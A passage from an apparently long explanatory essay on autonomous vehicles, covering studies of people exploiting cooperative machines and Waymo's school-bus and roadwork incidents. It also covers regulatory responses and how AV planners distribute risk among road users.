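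Both fear of a collision and social rules restrain people from taking advantage of an AV. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats the choice as a calculation in which the time saved has to outweigh the penalty for breaking those rules. The penalty is greater when a police officer is watching, and other pedestrians could increase it by disapproving or reduce it by stepping into the road themselves.

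### Do people treat cooperative machines worse?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat human and machine partners in nine online experiments with real money. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second, who can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI, which had been set up to cooperate as often as people did.

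| Game and decision | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final move | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Mistrust doesn't explain the difference. Among second players in the trust game, 83% had expected the AI to cooperate and 79% had expected a person to. In the stag hunt, where participants would have earned fewer points by betraying a cooperative partner, they treated AI and human partners about equally well. So they did not seem to want to beat the machine just for the sake of beating it. In the reciprocity game, those who took advantage of a kind AI also felt much less guilty than those who did the same to a person.

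The evidence is weaker for Chicken, the closest of these games to two cars meeting. The 13-point gap was statistically significant on the one-sided test used, but would have just missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. When the researchers repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated and the exploitation shrank. The repeat took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they thought people might have become more cautious and cooperative in general.

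The games also left out the passenger. Participants in the trust game still exploited the AI when told that it earned money for an institution, but Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that this is different from harming a particular person. A driver who refuses to let an AV in may be delaying someone on the way to hospital, or nobody at all, since nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard. If people are kinder to a car with someone visible inside, empty cars will be the easiest to take advantage of.

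A later experiment suggests that exploitation isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. Among second players in Japan, 56% cooperated with an AI in the trust game and 66% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma the two rates were almost identical. The results did not support the team's prediction, made before collecting the data, that Japanese participants would exploit machines.

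Guilt again followed the same pattern as behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The groups may have been too small to reveal a weaker tendency to exploit machines in Japan, and the data date from 2021, before many people had dealt with an AV or a capable chatbot. Still, the American result looks more like a social habit than a fixed feature of how people treat machines. The same cautious AV settings could work well in one country and leave cars stuck in another.

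Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 paper, said in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) that autonomous cars will create their own traffic jams at the side of the road if nobody lets them join the traffic.

### Turn-taking with automatic steering

Automation may also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people in 150 pairs drive small robot cars over the internet, watching through an onboard camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, so at least one had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and players earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

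Some cars only sounded a warning, while others automatically braked, swerved at the last moment, or did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table gives the share of rounds in which players were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
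| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players time to see what the other would do. When players could not send messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering reduced it to 4.7%, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run, but loses 4 for swerving by hand or 3 if the car swerves automatically. If the other driver swerves, going straight earns 10 points and swerving earns 6. If the other driver goes straight, going straight earns 7, because the car swerves automatically, and swerving by hand still earns 6. Because automatic steering prevents the head-on crash, going straight earns more in that round whatever the other driver does.

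Turn-taking would still earn an average of 8 a round in this example, compared with 7 when both always go straight. In the experiment, though, players with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including the pairs in other groups who had managed to take turns. With messages available, they averaged $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 for those who had only a warning. They no longer needed to take turns, and judging by earnings alone, it is hard to call the loss of that courtesy a failure. But players were more satisfied with a partner who had given way, regardless of how much they earned.

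The results for cars with both kinds of assistance are better evidence that something besides incentives affected how players behaved. The automatic swerve in these cars was slower than giving way by hand, so players would have done better by taking turns. Yet with messages available, pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, about a fifth of the rate for drivers with only a warning. They also sent fewer messages. Shirado and colleagues think the technology stopped players from seeing the encounter as a shared problem.

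The researchers then switched the steering assistance off halfway through for 15 pairs, and those pairs did not start giving way significantly more. Automation may have a lasting effect on how people treat each other. But the sample was small, and these pairs had never driven together without the assistance, so five rounds may have been too few for them to develop a custom of giving way.

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, with 120 pairs of people driving either physical robot cars or virtual ones. People communicated and reciprocated more with the physical cars, but automatic steering had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. This supports the earlier result, although much the same team ran both experiments. It also suggests that purely virtual tests may understate how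 courteous people are.

Both experiments involved driver assistance, with a human driving each car. An AV has no driver, so other motorists have no one to thank or repay. A town with many AVs could have fewer of the exchanges that teach drivers to expect courtesy, but these experiments can't show whether that would make people less courteous to other humans.

### Driving more assertively

An obvious answer to being pushed around is to push back. In 2025 Waymo managers told the *San Francisco Chronicle* and the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had made its cars more assertive, because overly passive ones disrupted traffic and would be hard to run in large numbers in a busy city. In October of that year, Tesla gave its supervised driver-assistance system a profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. Waymo chose one manner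 of driving for its whole fleet, whereas Tesla let each owner choose. (Deliberate speeding and rolling stops raise the further question of when a car may break the law.)

One argument for making AVs more assertive is that hesitation is itself dangerous. According to a 2018 analysis cited by Schwarting and colleagues, human drivers rear-ended the AV in 57% of crashes involving AVs in California, often because the AV did something they didn't expect. The figure comes from early test vehicles and doesn't show how many of those crashes a more assertive car would have avoided. But hesitation could plausibly cause such crashes. A driver who sees the car ahead start to pull out will often look away to check for traffic, and may hit that car if it then stops.

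Giving way also affects traffic flow, since a car that waits for a perfect gap delays everyone behind it. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* compared different ways for AVs to be courteous. In moderate and heavy traffic, a strategy it calls "egoism" kept traffic moving better and shared the delay more fairly than one it calls "altruism" at the same overall level of courtesy, but egoism was less safe. Courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic.

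Some changes make a car more assertive without making anyone less safe. An AV that indicates early, holds a steady speed and then commits to a gap that was always large enough is easier for other road users to predict than one that creeps and stops. Accepting a smaller gap does reduce safety. In the Autoware example earlier, cutting the margin from 4 seconds to 2 gets the passenger through sooner, but it leaves a closer pass for the pedestrian, who doesn't have the passenger's protection of a steel body and airbags.

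*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which people were willing to take on risk themselves to benefit other road users. A vehicle setting that saves riders time by putting a pedestrian at greater risk does the reverse. People may, however, be more generous in a survey than when they are in a hurry.

Assertiveness is also a flawed defence against exploitation, because any acceptable AV will brake in the end, however assertively it approaches, and people who test it will find that out. In the junction game, when a collision would be very harmful, a little doubt about whether the car would stop was enough to keep a pedestrian on the kerb. But that doubt has to be justified, and a company could justify it only by having its cars sometimes drive at people they could have stopped for, which would be indefensible.

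Assertiveness is therefore most useful when the other person is willing to wait but hesitates or misunderstands, and needs to know that the AV is going. It is less useful against someone who has learned that the car always stops. Disapproval from bystanders or a penalty for dangerous cutting-in might deter that person without putting anyone in front of a car that won't brake. Judging the changes Waymo and Tesla made would require crash and near-miss rates from before and after, counted separately for people inside and outside the cars.

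### Smoothing traffic for strangers

Giving way usually helps one driver whom the AV can see, but a car can also help hundreds of people behind it by not matching every change in speed of the traffic in front. Stop-and-go waves form in dense traffic even without a crash or roadworks. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and some way back the cars come to a halt. A car that leaves a longer gap and holds a steady speed can absorb the slowdown by letting the gap shrink instead of braking.

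Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, demonstrated this on a circular track with just over 20 cars. When people drove all the cars, stop-and-go waves appeared. Controlling the speed of one car damped the waves and cut total fuel use by up to 40%. However, nobody could change lanes on the track, so the same drivers followed the controlled car throughout.

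In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested traffic-smoothing software in 100 cars during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. People steered and supervised while the software controlled the speed, so the cars were not AVs. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes how some of the software learned its behaviour in simulations built from recorded traffic on the same motorway. Rewarding only energy savings would have taught the software to stop in the road, so the researchers limited how small or large the gap to the car ahead could become. They also penalised the fuel used by the human drivers behind, so that the controlled car would not save fuel by making them use more.

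The team estimated fuel use from the movements of traffic recorded by roadside cameras. Energy use around the controlled cars appeared to be 15 to 20% lower, and drivers behind one seemed to use less the closer they were to it. The team called this a trend and noted that precise measurements are hard to get from so much video. Traffic also varies from morning to morning, so the test is better evidence that smoothing can work on an open motorway than of how much fuel it saves.

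The formula for social value orientation explains why so few drivers would smooth traffic unprompted. Suppose smoothing delays a driver by 3 seconds and saves 1 second for each of the 20 cars behind her. If she considers only the car directly behind her, she needs an angle above about 72° to find it worthwhile. If she counts all 20, about 9° is enough. Drivers can't see that far back, but an engineer can include the time saved by every car in the queue in an autonomous vehicle's reward function.

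Drivers in the next lane can also move into the long gap, and each one who does takes up some of the space that was absorbing the wave. The controlled car then has to slow down to reopen the gap, or accept a shorter one and smooth the traffic less. The Tennessee software limits the length of the gap partly for this reason, because a long gap works only while most other drivers stay out of it.

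## When a road rule should give way

Letting someone merge is a courtesy, so an AV can be more or less generous about it and stay within the law. The decision is harder when the situation seems to warrant breaking the law. Human drivers often break the rule in such cases, usually without consequence. But when driving software is programmed to break a rule, someone at the company has decided in advance that every car in the fleet will do the same.

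### Three rules that drivers break

The van stopped beside a solid centre line, from the rulebook example, is the easiest case because going round it is often legal. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Many American states let drivers cross to get round an obstruction if they yield to oncoming traffic. An AV that stayed behind the van would be applying the prohibition without its exceptions. But the AV has to distinguish a van that is unloading from the last car in a queue at a red light, since both are stationary. If it pulled out to pass the queue, it would end up facing oncoming traffic with no space to pull back in.

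Speed limits have no such exception. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding. He argued that driving more slowly than the other cars could be dangerous. This is partly right, since a slow car makes others brake and change lanes. But a car that crashes at 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy than one that crashes at 65. European lorries limited to about 56 mph also share motorways with much faster cars, and other drivers overtake them.

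The third case is rolling through a stop sign. In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their supervised driver-assistance software did this by design. The software could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the roads had limits of 30 mph or less and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature and disabled it with a software update.

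Tesla's conditions were fairly careful. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², a car stops from 5.6 mph in about 1.8 metres, so anyone the car had detected was in little danger. But every condition about other people depended on the car detecting them. A full stop gives some protection to a cyclist the sensors have missed, because the car waits before entering the junction and has another chance to detect her. Stopping also shows her that the car is yielding.

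### Strict obedience or a careful driver's judgement

One argument for making AVs obey every rule is that other people plan around the rules. Another is that companies shouldn't decide when a rule can be broken. A driver who rolls through a stop sign makes a judgement about one junction, and she can explain her reasons to a court. A company makes that judgement once, for junctions its engineers have never visited, and it profits from the time saved. On this view, if a rule is too strict, legislators should change it in public. A third argument is that each exception adds a condition the software could handle incorrectly.

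Strict obedience isn't always possible, because road rules can conflict. A driver at a red light with an ambulance behind her has to either block it or cross the stop line. Legislators also wrote traffic law for people, expecting drivers to use some judgment and the police to use some discretion. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, asked the public whether autonomous vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. None of these questions has an obvious answer for every situation. For example, mounting an empty pavement to let a fire engine through is quite different from mounting it to get round a queue.

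The alternative is to ask what a careful driver would do. This standard works well for the van, since a careful driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round it. It is less helpful with speeding, because many people who drive 10 mph over the limit consider themselves careful. It works for the stop sign only if "careful" means something stricter than "typical". Plenty of experienced drivers roll through, but a learner who did so on a driving test would probably fail.

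Crossing the centre line to pass the van differs from speeding or rolling through a stop in who gains and who bears the risk. The line is there to prevent head-on crashes, and crossing it when the other lane is visibly empty creates very little of that danger, while waiting would delay everyone behind. When a car speeds or rolls through a stop, its passengers save time and people outside the car bear much of the added risk. A company has a much weaker case for letting its cars break those rules, even if they drive skilfully.

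That argument applies to rules a company breaks knowingly. Waymo's most serious trouble with regulators in 2025 and 2026 came from cars breaking rules they were meant to follow, because another instruction took priority or because the software or a remote assistant misread the situation.

### The stopped school bus

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Children may be crossing the road, and the bus can hide them.

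In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation the next month. According to the agency, the car first stopped, then steered round the front of the bus. It passed the crossing arm close to students who were getting off, then drove past the stop arm on the other side.

In December 2025, Waymo explained why its cars had driven past stopped school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the stop arm to get out of the way, so an instruction meant as a courtesy to buses overrode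 the law that protects children getting off them.

The courtesy feature already existed, but the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as impeding a priority vehicle when the car should have stayed put. The cars were already stopping or had stopped for the bus, so detection was not the main problem. They moved illegally because the prediction was wrong and the software ranked avoiding an obstruction above staying stopped for the bus. Engineers who tested this ranking before August might have found nothing wrong, because the old predictions rarely brought the two rules into conflict. The remedy changed the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority.

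Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and said that no collisions had occurred. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Austin's school district had used cameras on its buses to count 19 cases by 20 November, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Both totals can be right only if at least seven of the Austin cases brought no citation or had a different cause. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any before late August can't have come from the August release.

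The district asked Waymo to stay off the road while students were getting on and off buses. In an email on 24 November, published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

Waymo had finished installing the new software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled these situations better than people do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin reported a 20th citation by 1 December and had 23 documented cases by late January. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he also pointed out that human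 drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. The problem did exist before AVs, but human drivers also pass far more school buses, so comparing the totals is of little use until each is divided by the number of stopped buses encountered.

### A wrong answer from the remote assistant

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a different failure. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

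The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt.

The software was right to stop and ask for help when it identified a possible reason to wait, and it did so with plenty of time to spare. The failures were the human's wrong answer and a design that let that answer alone release the car.

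An invented calculation shows why one answer may not be enough. Suppose the car's own sensors make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly once in 50 times. After hearing "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is nearly a one-in-six chance that children are getting on or off. If the sensors had put the probability at 50%, the same answer would have cut it to 2%. A sensible rule would therefore take into account the car's estimate before it asked. It would also weigh the two mistakes differently, because waiting unnecessarily would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while wrongly going could kill a child. A second assistant could check any answer that contradicts strong sensor evidence.

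That morning, the standards "drive as people do" and "drive as a careful person would" required opposite actions. A careful driver would have waited, but an AV that copied the five human drivers would have passed the bus. So would an AV trained by imitation on that street, if the recordings were typical.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, and the NTSB is investigating that case too, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the total isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's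 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed.

Most of the cases came after the fix, but the rate per bus could still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA has had much longer since then to collect reports. Still, the later cases can't be few. Austin alone had 19 cases by 20 November 2025, at most five of them after the updates began. If NHTSA counted all 19, at least 14 came before the updates, so a majority afterwards means at least 15 later cases.

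Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If that holds, later changes may have worked where the first fix fell short. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and someone pursues it, so an absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations would be. The query may also separate cases where the ranking failed again from cases like the one on East Oltorf Street, which the December recall was not designed to prevent.

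### Driving between the cones

Roadworks create another conflict between rules. A planner can represent a closed, coned-off lane as a wide, empty strip of smooth road. Suppose a lorry drifts towards an AV from one side and there is a row of cones on the other. If the planner's cost function penalises passing close to a lorry heavily and passing between cones lightly, the car would move into the closed lane. That path would score as safer, but the score would not account for the workers a few hundred metres ahead unless the planner treated cones as a sign that people may be in the lane.

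On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. This wording leaves open whether the fault lay in how the software ranked its priorities, in its perception, or in both, and the answer may differ between cars. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo says those cars did not recognise the signs, so the Phoenix cases look like failures of perception.

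Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, described construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". He told CBS News he had thought he and his fiancée were going to die, according to *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

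Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and made changes that addressed both possible causes. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better and give them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car in possible construction zones, which helps even when the software cannot reliably identify what is ahead. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures, expanded remote assistance, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

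Waymo cars began entering closed freeway lanes again, and on 5 November three entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, including three on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive in order to avoid closures. The company then recalled about 4,500 vehicles.

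There were 13 known incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo had extended its freeway service in between, so the rate per mile may well have fallen, but the June remedy clearly did not solve the problem. Nobody outside the company can say how much the remedy helped, because they don't know how many roadworks the cars passed correctly.

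### A police traffic break

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incident, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that others could clear debris, a procedure called a traffic break. There is no sign, so drivers have to understand from the patrol cars' movements and lights that they must stay behind. A Waymo car tried to get past, and officers used their own cars to block it. Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video of the car edging towards an opening, hesitating, and finally returning to the queue.

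Here, going round an obstruction conflicted with obeying the police. Going round is often right, as with the van, but a police instruction normally takes priority over it and even over a green light. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the car had failed to detect some of an officer's hand signals, which would be a failure of perception. But the car could equally have detected the patrol cars and classified them as slow vehicles to overtake, or ranked the instruction too low. Waymo hasn't published a cause that would settle which of these happened.

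Hawkins also doubted that remote assistance would arrive in time on a freeway. At 70 mph, a car covers over 300 metres in the 10 seconds that a quick answer might take. The car can slow down while it waits, but other drivers don't expect it to slow sharply for no visible reason. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A human driver who misread the situation would have understood an officer shouting through the window.

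California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban five days later, calling Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and citing the repeated incursions into places where people were working. The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed the May incidents, CBS News reports. Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, which is hard to reconcile with 11 incursions in six weeks. Still, the company went further than the order required by suspending freeway rides in other states. It continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

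### When the traffic lights went dark

When traffic lights fail, the usual rule is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Waymo's software applied that rule during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, according to Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, yet groups of its cars stood motionless at junctions.

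Waymo explained that its cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After 10 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. This problem does not appear on an ordinary day, because few junctions lose power at the same time.

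The software had apparently recognised the dark lights and chosen the right rule. But it had to check with human assistants before acting, even if the wait blocked the junction, and they couldn't keep up. The assistant on East Oltorf Street had been wrong rather than slow. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. When dozens of cars wait for confirmation together, a step that seems cautious for one car may put someone in an ambulance at risk.

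After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. The cars would then rely less on assistants, but this would also remove a check that could catch a mistake. The right balance probably differs between a school bus, where waiting an unnecessary minute does almost no harm, and a junction that fire engines need to cross.

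### Who answers for a breach

A human driver who illegally passes a school bus may be fined and, if she keeps doing it, lose her licence. An AV has no driver to punish, so the authorities have to act against the company. Austin issued several $300 citations to Waymo, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. At that rate, 24 violations would total $7,200, which is trivial for a company that provides over half a million rides a week. The citations mattered more as evidence, because they gave federal investigators a dated record of what the cars had done.

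California's DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A separate state law, in force since July, lets an officer issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must report each notice to the DMV, which controls its permits. A notice that might lead to a restriction on the whole fleet should worry a company much more than a $300 fine.

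A recall is a federal procedure for correcting safety defects. For a robotaxi, it usually means a software update, since the company owns the cars and can change them remotely. Waymo had finished installing the school-bus fix three weeks before it filed the recall, so the filing repaired nothing, but it put the company's account of the cause on record, and NHTSA could then check that account against later incidents. The company writes the account itself, however, and it can be vague, as the "and/or" in the roadworks report shows. The NTSB investigates independently and can recommend improvements but not order them. It expected its school-bus investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its findings are due in 2027.

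Permit limits have had the clearest effect. The April rules let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations without shutting down the rest. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV applied the freeway ban to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The ban has no end date, and to have it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in the recall query NHTSA has to work out whether the school-bus fix was good enough. Austin's school district had the most direct knowledge of the danger but no power to impose limits, so it could only request them.

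Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard of conduct, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge careless driving against a competent and careful driver, so driving past a school bus would not become acceptable because five other people had done it. The Act also requires an AV to be able to drive legally, defined as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act therefore combines the two positions in the argument about obedience. A car that occasionally misjudged a junction could pass both tests, but one designed to roll through every stop sign would fail the legal test even if it did so carefully.

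A company that obtains authorisation for an AV in Britain takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots under separate permits before then. There has therefore not yet been a dispute over the British standard like the one over Waymo's school-bus fix.

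United Nations vehicle regulations apply in countries that have adopted them, and the United States has not. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h and requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is in. But it is written for vehicles with a person who can take over when asked, so it does not cover AVs in the strict sense. In January 2026, UN experts agreed on a draft of a broader regulation that would include driverless vehicles. The draft again uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark.

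The UN system requires approval before sale, while American companies certify their own vehicles and federal regulators mostly intervene afterwards. No federal official had to approve the August 2025 release that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Prior approval might have caught the fault, but only if the examiners had thought to test how the rule about not obstructing a school bus worked when the bus was stopped, a combination Waymo's own engineers had missed.

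## Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

An AV that obeys every traffic law can still choose where to drive within its lane, how far below the speed limit to go, within reason, and how much of a gap to leave to the car in front. Each of these choices moves risk from one person to another.

Moving away from an oncoming lorry protects the passenger but brings the car closer to a cyclist at the kerb. Driving faster saves the passenger time but worsens the injuries of any pedestrian the car hits. A short following distance endangers the people in the car ahead, while a long one delays everyone behind and encourages other drivers to cut in.

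Engineers have known this for years. A 2014 Google patent, which Krügel and Uhl describe, covers a car that moves away from a lorry within its lane, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. It also covers leaving extra room beside vulnerable road users. In other patents, Google and later Waymo set out a way to score each possible action by adding up its risks. Cars on the road may not do what these patents describe.

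Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in 2016 that the ethics of AVs should focus on managing risk rather than on trolley problems, thought experiments in which someone must choose who dies. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argued in 2018 for studying mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. Part of his argument is about scale, since one setting in a fleet's software affects every cyclist in the city.

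### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an AV catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road as a lorry approaches from the other direction. It can pass close to the cyclist or pass wide, nearer the lorry. The figures in this invented example are serious injuries per million passes, excluding injuries to the lorry driver, who is unlikely to be hurt either way.

| Option | Cyclist | AV's passenger | Total | Highest individual risk | Difference |
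|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass wide | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: pass close | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A planner that minimises total risk would pass close to the cyclist. A planner that protects the worst-off, meaning whoever faces the highest risk, would pass wide, because that lowers the highest risk from 1.2 to 0.8. A planner that tries to make the two risks equal would also pass wide.

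If a fleet made 3 million such passes a quarter, passing close would prevent about one serious injury overall every ten months, but it would double the number of injured cyclists from 1.8 to 3.6 a quarter. The passenger chose the journey and gets home sooner because the car overtakes, while the cyclist gains nothing. That seems a good enough reason to leave cyclists more room, even though the total number of serious injuries would be slightly higher.

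But neither fairness rule works well alone. A planner that considered only equality would choose a risk of 5 for each person over the wide pass's 0.6 and 0.8, because the two risks would be equal. A planner that minimized only the worst-off person's risk would greatly increase everyone else's to lower it slightly.

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that AVs adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, so that pedestrians and cyclists have protection similar to other road users'. AVs would need to take more care around cyclists than around cars, because leaving both the same gap puts the cyclist in more danger than the driver. The group also raised the ethical question of how AVs continually distribute risk, and treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of the same problem.

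### A planner that weighs five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned this advice into a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. The planner combines five principles: minimise total risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for a danger, and keep risk below an acceptable maximum.

The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would pose to every road user. It calculates the risk at each moment along the path, then takes the highest value. To estimate harm, it first calculates how much a collision between road users A and B would change A's speed:

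Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,910 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second hits the back of a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together and travelling at 5, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.55 metres per second and the car's by only 0.45. A second formula, which the team fitted to American crash records, converts the change in speed and the part of the vehicle hit into the probability of a serious injury or worse. It has separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. The team deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

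Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity and accepts a path from a lower level only if the higher ones are empty. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level. In the paper's illustration, overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, so the car stays behind.

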